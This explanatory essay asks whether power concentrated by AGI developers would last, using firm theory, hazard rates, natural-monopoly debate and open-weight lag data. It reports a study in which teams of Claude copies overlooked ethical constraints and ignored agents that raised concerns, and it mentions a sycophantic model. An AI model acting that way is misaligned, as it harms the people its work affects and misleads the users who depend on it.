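# Whether power concentrated by AGI would last: the evidence from companies, empires and computing

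## What it would mean for concentrated AI power to last or break up

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all work at least as well and as cheaply as a human. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, are trying to build it. If they succeed, they may gain more economic and political power than any company has had before, and people disagree about whether that power would last. Some expect these companies to grow, overreach and break up, as earlier empires and dominant companies did. Others think AGI would remove the causes of those earlier declines, so whoever is most powerful when it arrives could remain so indefinitely.

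The disagreement was aired publicly in August 2026, when Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Atreides Management, discussed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the podcast *All-In*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World* quotes him as saying he had heard from "multiple people I trust" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of a time when the company "might be the only private company in the world". "Private" must mean "not owned by a government" here, since Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public. It raised a record $81.3 billion from that sale in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Baker's next remarks support this reading. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), a Chinese account that translates most of the exchange,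 has him describing a world with only Anthropic and the various governments. He added that he would probably not bet on that outcome.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the story "completely false" on X. He wrote that concentrated economic power was among the company's biggest worries and that governments should not let any company have that much leverage. Sasha de Marigny, who runs Anthropic's communications, replied "Complete and utter nonsense", as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*. Amodei answered Baker at length on 15 August but did not mention the quotation, as David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast, soon pointed out. Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight, then said that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it. The quotation remains in dispute,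 because Baker gave it second-hand from people he did not name and Anthropic denies it.

Amodei wrote that "AI is *structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power," and he attributed this to scaling laws, not regulation. Scaling laws are the observed pattern that a model's performance improves as its makers put more resources into building it (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). If more resources reliably lead to a better model, the companies with the most resources tend to have the best ones. Amodei granted that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, help somewhat, but he thought they mostly shift the concentration to "those with the most compute and chips".

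That claim is about how much power a few companies will hold, not whether they will be the same companies in thirty years.

### Some terms

The cost condition in the definition of AGI matters because an AI system that does a lawyer's work at ten times the lawyer's cost would replace few lawyers and shift little power. "Nearly all work" also includes the work of managers, soldiers, civil servants and AI researchers, so the arguments about AGI apply well beyond the software market.

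The AGI transition is the period in which companies build AGI and it spreads through the economy, government and the military. It could take two years or forty, and much depends on its length.

A leading developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best existing level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A leading developer need not own its compute. Anthropic rents a data centre called Colossus 1, with about 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands* (Harry and Anthony, 2026). SpaceX also owns xAI, which makes a competing model, and either side can end the lease on ninety days' notice. Anyone measuring how concentrated AI power is therefore has to specify what they are counting, because the company with the best models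 may not own the most chips.

### Concentration and turnover

Concentration is the share of a resource or of power that the few largest holders have at a given time. Turnover is the rate at which others replace them. People often treat the two as the same, which causes much of the confusion about whether dominance "lasts".

Suppose three firms each hold 30% of a market, and small firms share the remaining 10%. Roughly once a decade, one of the three fails or falls behind and a newcomer takes over its 30%. After a century there have been about ten replacements, and probably none of the original three is left. The top three firms have still held 90% of the market throughout, even though a business historian would say that nobody stays on top of it for long.

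In another market, the same three firms could stay on top for the whole century while their joint share falls from 90% to 45%. They would have lost half of their dominance even though they were still the top three.

Whether people should worry more about concentrated AI power lasting or breaking up depends on what they fear. In a February 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with power concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident", and with a certain randomness in which few people end up running these companies (Angelo 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voiced a similar fear that a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say (Wheatley 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*).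 Turnover does little to address either worry, because most people still have no say if a new handful takes over every ten years. It does help against a different danger, that one group becomes so entrenched that nobody can ever remove it.

### Four outcomes

Suppose, then, that the AGI transition leaves a few companies with great power. There are broadly four things that can happen next.

The same holder can keep power. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. The one company left in Baker's story would be an example if it lasted that long.

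Power can also stay concentrated while its holders change, as in the market with ten replacements. A developer could lead for one decade, then lose in the next to a rival that becomes just as powerful.

Power can also disperse. One way is fragmentation, where one holder's power divides among several independent successors, as when a court breaks up a company or an empire splits into kingdoms. Another is for everyone else to catch up while the original holder stays intact. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes roughly this kind of market, in which the best models perform much alike, free competitors trail the leaders by only a few months, and the leaders have little time to earn back what they spent. If that is right, Anthropic and OpenAI might never become powerful enough to overreach. Baker hopes for dispersal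 and wants as many AI systems as possible to exist, so that at least one is likely to share his values.

Finally, power can pass to a different kind of holder, most obviously a state. The East India Company ruled much of India until the British Crown took over in 1858. The historian William Dalrymple presented the company as a precedent for today's corporate power in a *New York Times* essay of August 2026, which Joe is Wypoxic (2026) recommends in *Reining in Corporate Power has Always Been Thus*. The title of the Schneier on Security piece calls for this outcome. There are also milder proposals. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had proposed giving Washington a 5% stake in the company, an arrangement that might extend to other developers. A source then told Reuters that Anthropic and the administration had held no such talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic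 and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. In September Amodei called it "very strange" that a private company is building this technology and said that "the government and the public needs to have a stake", in remarks posted by the journalist Rupar (2026). He gave this as the reason Anthropic has supported regulation, so he may not have meant shares.

These proposals differ a lot in how much power they would move. A 5% shareholding leaves the managers in charge, while nationalisation gives control to the state. Transferring power to a state doesn't disperse it, and may leave it as concentrated as before, or more so if the state adds control of AI to the army and police it already has. Companies and the state could also share power. Readers of *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay that starts from Baker's remark, asked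 whether a company or a country would become dominant. The author replied that if Anthropic and OpenAI stay neck and neck, the most likely dominant power is a combination of groups inside the US government and a few critical groups of developers.

### The argument that power would break up

The case for break-up generalises from history. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The companies that build AGI grow very large, in wealth and in political influence.
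2. Size leads to overreach, meaning expansion past the point where the costs of control and the resistance provoked exceed the gains.
3. Overreach brings on resistance from outside or failure from within.
4. The power then fragments among several successors.

The conclusion is that concentrated AI power, however extreme, is a phase.

Early revenue figures give the growth premise some support. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion by May 2026, according to Benzinga, and Kahn put it at $65 billion in August. The usual examples of resistance are military. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all did well until their expansion slowed and their enemies, some of whom loathed one another, had time to unite. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* points to faint signs of the same reaction in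 the AI industry, in Meta's price war and in the large companies that publicly backed open-weight models when Anthropic did not.

Fragmentation depends on every step in the chain. If each of the last three steps followed from the one before it in 80% of cases, a company that had grown very large would end in fragmentation about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The last step also requires several smaller powers to replace the dominant one after it falls. Somebody who accepts the steps about overreach and resistance but doubts the one about fragmentation should expect turnover or a state takeover, without dispersal.

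### The argument that power would last

The opposing case accepts the growth premise, and can accept most of the history as well. What it denies is that the history carries over:

5. Companies stop growing, and lose ground to smaller ones, largely because human labour is costly to organise.
6. AGI can take the place of that labour, so a company that controls it can grow far past the old limits.
7. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and this AI research feedback loop lets the leader pull away before rivals or governments can combine against it.
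8. AGI also removes the internal causes of collapse, such as the deaths of leaders and the disloyalty of the people they depend on.

The conclusion is that power gained in the AGI transition could lock in.

The premise about human labour goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a company grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside. Meetings, misunderstandings and managers supervising other managers all add to the inside cost. If a company can start up AI agents in hours, and the agents can run whole projects alone, much of that cost goes away, along with the startup's usual advantage of being leaner and quicker. A reader of the same essay pointed out that fast communication makes it easier for any two AI systems to work together, including systems from different companies, so speed alone does not favour one giant over many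 small firms. The giant would have an advantage if copies of one developer's AI coordinate better with each other than with another developer's AI. The reader thought they probably would, and the author agreed.

The feedback-loop premise is about how fast the transition happens. In the essay's terms, a power reaches "escape velocity" when it can sustain its own growth and outpace any coalition against it. Its author thinks a transition spread over ten years is much less likely to produce such a power than a fast one.

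The two sides can therefore agree on all the historical dates and still disagree about whether power concentrated by AGI would last. The relevant evidence concerns how quickly dominant companies and states have lost their position, and whether the causes of those losses would still operate once AI does most of the work.

### Hazard rates and half-lives

Evidence about how quickly things end often comes as a hazard rate, the chance that something still in existence ends in the next year. Imagine a hundred companies with a hazard rate of 2%. About two disappear in the first year, then about 2% of the remaining 98, then 2% of what is left after that. The number of survivors shrinks by the same proportion each year, and if the rate (written λ) never changes, the share that survives for t years is

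S(t) = e^(−λt)

where e is the constant 2.718. The half-life is the time it takes for half of them to go. Setting S(t) to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 / λ, or roughly 0.693 / λ. For the hundred companies:

λ = 0.02, so half-life = 0.693 / 0.02 ≈ 35 years, and S(100) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.135

About thirteen or fourteen of the hundred would see their hundredth year. (Strictly, the formula treats λ as a continuous rate, and the chance of ending within one year is 1 − e^(−λ), here 1.98%. For small rates the difference hardly matters.)

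The formula also shows how low the hazard rate would have to be for power to be effectively permanent. Reducing the rate tenfold, to 0.2% a year, raises the half-life to about 350 years. A 99% chance of lasting a thousand years would require a rate of about one in 100,000 per year, some 2,000 times lower than the 2% in the example. AGI could make dominant companies far more durable than any before them and still leave their hazard rate well above that level.

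Real hazard rates can change with age. A person's chance of dying rises with age after childhood, while a new company may be most likely to fail in its first few years. When the rate changes, a single half-life can give a badly wrong estimate of how much longer the oldest survivors will last, and they matter most for lock-in.

How long concentrated power lasts also depends on what counts as its end. In the market where a newcomer replaces one of the three big firms about once a decade, each firm stays in the top three for thirty years on average, which means a hazard rate of about 3.3% a year and a half-life of 21 years. But the top three together hold 90% of the market throughout the century.

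## Why companies stop growing, and whether AI removes the limits

Growth must make companies less efficient in some ways, because otherwise one company would eventually do everything, and none has. Anyone who expects AGI to make concentration last has to show that these inefficiencies come mainly from employing people, and that AI workers would not cause similar ones.

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He argued that firms exist because buying on the market has costs beyond the price, such as finding out what things cost and negotiating a contract for each purchase. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow instructions within limits. But as a firm takes on more tasks, each new one tends to cost more to organise, and managers more often put people and equipment to the wrong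 use. Workers may also cost more, since some would rather run a small business than a department of a large one. Coase expected these costs to rise faster when a firm's activities were far apart or unlike one another.

A distant headquarters makes mistakes partly because it lacks information that people on the ground have. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made this argument against the central planning of whole economies, but it also applies to large companies. His examples were a shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty and someone who knows that a machine is standing idle. Such knowledge cannot reach the centre as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter. So planners have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices the little he needs to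 know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, though most of them don't know why the price rose.

Employees can also know what the owners want and do something else. *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997) surveys the research on this and other disadvantages of size. As a company grows, its senior managers answer less to shareholders and tend to favour size over profit. They keep failed projects going, and departments doctor the information they send upwards. Bonuses could correct some of this, but a badly designed bonus rewards the wrong behaviour, so large companies tend to pay by seniority and position.

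Canbäck concluded that the number of employees a company can manage effectively limits its growth. That number had hardly changed over the years, although companies had grown in output and assets. He also found that nobody had coherently measured the disadvantages of size, so the evidence for a human limit was indirect. If he was right about headcount, a company that adds output without adding people might never reach the limit.

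### Williamson's loss-of-control model

One of these costs is that a chain of command can garble instructions on the way down and reports on the way up. The economist Oliver Williamson turned this cost into a formula in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes one in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and ended up with a recognisable cat.

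Suppose every manager supervises ten people. The head of the company has ten direct subordinates, they have a hundred between them, and the sixth layer down has a million workers. If a share α of an instruction's intent survives each layer, the share that survives n layers is αⁿ. For the million workers, with α at 95% and then at 99%:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

If each layer of management preserves 95% of the intent passed down to it, about a quarter of the work at the bottom serves some purpose other than the one the head of the company had in mind.

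The same loss determines how large the company should be. Each new layer multiplies the payroll by about ten but useful output by only ten times α. Suppose the payroll, including managers, is 80% of what the output would be worth if nothing were lost, and ignore other costs. At α = 0.95, profit peaks at four layers, or 10,000 workers. With a fifth layer the company loses money, because its output is worth only 77% (0.95⁵) of the lossless value, which is less than the payroll. At α = 0.99, profit keeps rising until the twenty-second layer, which would need 10²² workers. The company would run out of customers long before that, so in this example, going from 95% to 99% effectively removes loss of control as a limit on size.

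The numbers are only illustrative. Walmart employs about two million people and makes a profit, so real companies either lose less than 5% per layer or find ways to correct the losses. More important for AI, Williamson expected intent to be lost even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want, and conflicting aims add to that loss.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also simulated a boss and a perfectly obedient subordinate over 100 rounds of decisions. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly and did not recover. They got this result only after assuming that a boss who asks poor questions receives disproportionately poor answers. Control had not collapsed when they made the relationship proportional. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that every large organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, but this does not undermine the simpler point about honest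 subordinates.

### A company staffed by copies

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that the obstacles to unlimited growth may be peculiar to humans. People communicate slowly and know more than they can put into words, and most would rather not work. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to train them not to shirk. When one agent learns something on the job, the company can copy it to all the others.

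In Williamson's model, AI managers could make the hierarchy much flatter. If each could supervise a thousand agents, a million agents would need only two layers, and about 90% of the intent would survive even if each layer passed on only 95%. The head of the company could also send the same text directly to every agent. Some intent would still be lost, because a person or an AI would have to interpret an instruction such as "cut costs without annoying customers" to turn it into a million different tasks. Reports would also still need condensing on the way up, particularly if the reader at the top is human.

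Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, emphasizes aims instead of speed. In many industries, large companies have an advantage because they can spread their fixed costs over more sales. Merging monopolies brings a further gain. If one monopoly mines ore and another makes steel, the first adds a markup to the ore and the second adds another to the steel. A merged company would get the ore at the cost of mining it, and could sell more steel at a lower price. Human companies forgo many of these gains because their coordination costs rise faster than their headcount.

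Much of that cost, on this view, arises because people want different things, so they withhold information and spend time checking up on one another. If every worker were an AGI that tried to do what the chief executive intended, nearly all of it would disappear. On efficiency grounds alone, Wei Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI should not run everything. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* also suggests that some countries might nationalise all their productive resources and put one AGI in charge, to outcompete countries unwilling to do the same.

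However, shared aims may not be enough. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams made up of copies of one model with a single copy doing the same tasks. In ten tasks, the team acted as a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a business proposal. The researchers modelled these tasks on conduct that US regulators had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending. In two more tasks, the team wrote software, either to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

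With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single copy on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, "ethics" meant following the constitution Anthropic publishes for its models. All the copies had the same training, so the difference came from how they divided the work. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, overlooked ethical constraints that nobody had written into their part of the task. A few agents raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. This is close to Williamson's account, in which intent gets lost between subordinates who have no private interests to pursue.

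The gap varies by model. With Opus 4.5, a newer model, it nearly closed in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, though it stayed the same size in news recommendation. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in OpenAI's GPT models. The business scores suggest that a company has something to gain from adding agents. The AI teams lost whatever the instructions did not repeat at every level, and better models, or managers that write better instructions, could probably recover much of it.

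A harder problem is that the agents may not share the chief executive's aims from the start. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI's rewards to writing a contract. Neither can cover everything, so a developer cannot be sure what the resulting agent is trying to achieve. A company in that position would need auditors and monitoring, which are among the costs Wei Dai expects to disappear. Copies that keep learning from different work might also develop different aims over the years.

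Identical copies also make identical mistakes. If a thousand loan officers each misjudge a different 1% of applicants, their errors partly cancel out. A thousand copies of one model would all misjudge the same kind of applicant, and the bank could make thousands of bad loans before anyone noticed. Hadfield and Koh cite the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in fifteen minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse. Shared errors make a giant company more fragile, but they don't clearly favour small companies, which would make the same mistakes if they rented the same model.

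### Local knowledge at headquarters

Even if every employee were perfectly loyal, Hayek's problem would remain if headquarters could not find out what was happening locally. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model how AI might change that. They wrote the chapter for a volume on transformative AI from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organisation.

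Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example of two cafés in a chain. Each of the three can put in effort that no contract specifies in advance, such as learning what a neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards they negotiate how to divide the earnings. A manager who owns the café has something to fall back on if the negotiations fail, and so has more reason to make the effort. The question is whether the business as a whole does better when headquarters owns the cafés or when the managers do.

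Headquarters and the two managers divide the earnings by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. Three parties can join in six orders. A given manager joins last in two of them, and after headquarters but before the other manager in one. In the other three, the manager joins before headquarters, and in this model a manager without headquarters works alone. A manager's reward for extra effort therefore depends one third on what the effort adds when all three work together, one sixth on what it adds with headquarters only, and one half on what it adds when the manager works alone.

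Ownership changes the last two of those amounts. Take as one unit what the extra effort adds when the manager works with headquarters and a single café. If headquarters owns both cafés it can coordinate them, which multiplies that unit by g, but a manager alone then has no café and earns nothing. If the managers own the cafés, the effort adds one unit with headquarters and some fraction a of a unit alone. Central ownership gives the manager the stronger incentive when

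g/6 > 1/6 + a/2, which simplifies to g > 1 + 3a

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so meeting this condition is enough for central ownership to produce more. If a manager alone could achieve half as much (a = 0.5), coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5. If a is only 0.1, a multiple above 1.3 is enough.

Hayek's argument applies when each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. Headquarters and one manager can then run only that manager's café, even if headquarters owns both. The gain from coordination therefore no longer affects which form of ownership is better. Central ownership still takes away the manager's fallback, so local ownership always does better.

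AI changes the result through two channels. It can turn local knowledge into data, for example from sales records or recordings of how experts work. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the café, and the condition g > 1 + 3a applies again. AI also lets headquarters process more information. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, and the managers are all alike, the condition becomes

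g > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and a = 0.2, g must exceed 12 if headquarters can follow ten of them, but only 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger companies on average, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They see exceptions where a situation is too rare to have produced much data, where a machine has to react faster than a signal can travel to headquarters and back, or where the law requires or the public demands a human decision. They expect these cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

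The model shows how better AI could lead to centralisation, but it doesn't estimate the size of g. It treats the gain from coordination as the same for any combination of cafés, which the chapter itself calls a strong assumption. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could also lead to decentralisation. An independent café would have less need of the chain if it could rent an AI with as much knowledge of purchasing and pricing as the chain's headquarters. AI that wrote much more complete contracts would also weaken the case for centralisation, because ownership matters in the model only because contracts leave things out. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig doubt that contracts will ever be complete, since they expect machines to create new contingencies as fast as machines can plan for them.

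Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence is mostly about older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters used software to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. In both companies, decisions moved to headquarters once the information could be sent there. They also cite rising concentration in US industries, and research showing that companies that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than headcount. That research fits Canbäck's view that the limit is on the number of employees.

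None of this evidence tests AI that can do a manager's job. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small automated shop in its San Francisco office, and the shop failed to make a profit. We can learn something from this about the model's abilities at the time, but very little about how large a company of such models could grow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to later research to establish whether companies that adopt AI centralise their decisions, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. Headcount may also become a poor measure of a company's size. They quote a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that there will be billion-dollar companies with one employee.

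### If markets get cheaper too

AI may also make it cheaper to buy from other companies. Coase pointed out in a 1937 footnote that the telephone could make firms grow by reducing the cost of organising work inside them, but that they would shrink if it reduced the cost of using the market by more.

*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies that sell complete AI products for a single field, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the whole package because connecting separate services and dealing with the errors usually cost more than the supplier's premium. An AI agent could do that work, and customers would then pay one supplier only for the parts that were still hard to assemble. *The Headless Firm* (2026) extends this to companies in general, arguing that knowledge goes out of date ever faster and that a broad range of in-house skills becomes expensive to maintain.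 Some work would still stay in-house, such as work that depends on records that are costly to move to another system.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that somebody has to take responsibility for an AI system's output as well as produce it. If a hospital buys a diagnosis from a chain of outside agents and the diagnosis is wrong, some organisation has to answer for it. That could also be a reason to keep the work in-house, even when buying it is cheaper. Like the case for larger companies, these arguments are theoretical.

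Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs, and skills that carry over from one industry to another, cause a sudden shift from many specialised companies to a few that operate across many industries. But they also expect AI agents to make searching and buying easier. If the costs of organising a company and of using the market both fall, then by the reasoning in Coase's footnote, companies could become either larger or smaller.

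Inside costs could fall further if copies of one developer's AI work together better than AIs from different developers do. Readers' comments on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggest two ways this might happen. An AI that reliably follows instructions can copy itself and delegate work to the copies, and AIs with the same values can trust one another. In both cases, better alignment would also improve coordination. This would create a network effect, in which a developer's AI becomes more useful as more of it is used.

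Hadfield and Koh consider the same possibility and its opposite, that a different type of agent might do better by exploiting the common type. They also discuss research on agents that can read one another's source code before they act. In theory, such agents can commit to cooperating even in a one-off encounter where each would otherwise do better by cheating. If that worked in practice, AIs from rival developers might coordinate well too. For now, the advantage of copies is a plausible conjecture.

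Even if this argument is correct, one company need not end up doing everything, because a developer can rent the same model to thousands of companies. Copies that just follow instructions would then work for companies with conflicting interests. Two of them negotiating a contract would have little more reason to trust each other than two lawyers who went to the same university. But copies with the same fixed values could trust each other even when they work for different companies, so those companies could stay small and still deal with one another cheaply. The developer would gain from every new customer, and could become very powerful without employing many people or taking over its customers' businesses.

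## Whether a leading AI developer can keep its lead

A developer that rents the same model to thousands of companies loses its power over them once they can get an equally good model elsewhere. How soon that happens depends on how much a competing model costs to build and how much competitors can learn from the leader.

### The case that AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water is a familiar example, because a second set of pipes under the same street costs about as much as the first and delivers no extra water. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two companies would divide that quantity into Q1 and Q2, the market is a natural monopoly when

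C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI has the structure of a natural monopoly, and he argued it again with Ganesh Sitaraman in 2024. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra examined the same risk in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). Training a model is expensive, but using it to answer one more question is cheap. Suppose training costs F and each answer costs c. One developer can supply Q answers for F + cQ. Two developers who each train a model spend 2F + cQ on the same answers, so society wastes F on the second training run. The developer with more customers can also charge less, because it spreads its training costs over more answers.

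User data could add a network effect. Every conversation gives the developer data for improving its model, and a better model attracts more users, who supply more data. A small early lead could grow this way until no competitor could catch up. In a market with both features, a few companies would dominate and would rarely be displaced.

### Why high training costs may not keep rivals out

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject both parts of this argument. On costs, they say the size of the training bill matters relative to the size of the market. They use a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5 and estimate that answering ChatGPT's users costs about $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, one developer would spend $6 billion to serve the market and two would together spend $7 billion, or 17% more.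 If training cost $5 billion and answering cost $1 billion, a second developer would raise total spending by 83%. Many customers might pay 17% more to have a choice, since some prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, or find one better at code and the other at mathematics.

However, the $1 billion leaves out experiments, which use most of a developer's compute, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers lose money, which they attribute to heavy investment in research and growth. But if a company has to keep doing that research to stay ahead, the research is a fixed cost too, and a second developer adds much more than 17%.

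Goldstein and Salib next argue that a rival can wait for training to get cheaper. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast, Goldstein and Salib argue, a competitor could have built a parallel line a few years later for a fraction of the price, and the first company's monopoly would not have lasted.

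At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $600 million in six months and $125 million in two years. Falling costs alone therefore can't support Goldstein and Salib's claim that a model as good as today's best becomes cheap to train within six months.

They also rely on the scaling laws, under which performance rises as a power of training compute, with a small exponent. In the 2020 OpenAI paper they cite for this, a model's error in predicting text falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, that means

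10^0.05 ≈ 1.12

so the follower saves 90% of the compute and makes an error only 12% larger. It is hard to know how much the 12% matters, because a small difference in average error can separate a model that completes a long task from one that fails halfway.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024, about 21 months after GPT-4 came out, DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. That is less than a tenth of GPT-4's cost, whereas halving every eight months would have cut the cost to about a sixth in that time. Critics objected that the $5 million excludes the research that made the run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now repeat the run for about the same price because DeepSeek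 has done the research.

They argue that developers now rely less on user data to improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer is easy to check, such as one in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct attempts. For this, developers most need good problems and virtual environments for the model to practise in, which engineers can build without any customers. Too much training on what users like can even do harm, as OpenAI found when one of its models became sycophantic.

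Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again if models have to learn jobs such as an electrician's, which virtual environments simulate poorly. User data may matter sooner than that. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies one area that developers of closed models could come to dominate, potentially through reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. Open-weight developers get much less of that feedback when their models run on other people's computers.

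Google's history also suggests that an early lead is not secure. In 2017, its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had more money and computing infrastructure than any startup. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it, partly with investment from other technology giants. Their success is therefore better evidence of turnover among developers than of power moving away from big technology companies.

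### Thin margins and great power

Goldstein and Salib describe how a competitive AI industry could look in 2045. In their scenario, the world economy has grown by 10% a year to $672 trillion, about six times its present size. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of it, and each takes in $10 trillion a year, roughly fifteen times the revenue of Walmart or Amazon. But competition has forced profit margins down to 1%, about the same as an American grocery chain's. Each company earns a profit of $100 billion, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profit is now. Most of the benefit goes to everyone else, and wealth inequality may fall.

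Goldstein and Salib nonetheless call the four companies "immensely powerful". They don't explain how the companies would use that power, but it would presumably come from their control of important systems. Four boards of directors would control systems that do a seventeenth of the world's work, and governments and businesses would depend on those systems whether or not they made much money for shareholders. A company can have a great deal of political leverage with very little market power, which economists define as the ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing customers.

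If prices barely cover the cost of running the models, it isn't clear how developers would pay to train the next ones. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with two ping-pong ball factories that undercut each other until neither can recover what it cost to build. Their solution is that a leading developer is rewarded for innovating by the high profits it earns in the few months before others catch up. How well this works depends on how long the others take.

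### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of the delay compare open-weight models with closed ones, usually by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag of open-weight models with a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

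The gap shows no steady trend. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used a plot of the gap to predict that it would close on the date in the title, but Raschka found a gap of three months on that day.

Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

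The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, which are either short tasks or simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap has broadly held since, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well on three new networks as an Anthropic model from June.

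Public benchmarks may understate how far followers lag behind leaders. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and followers may do this more than leaders. If so, the true lag could be about twice the lag measured on public benchmarks.

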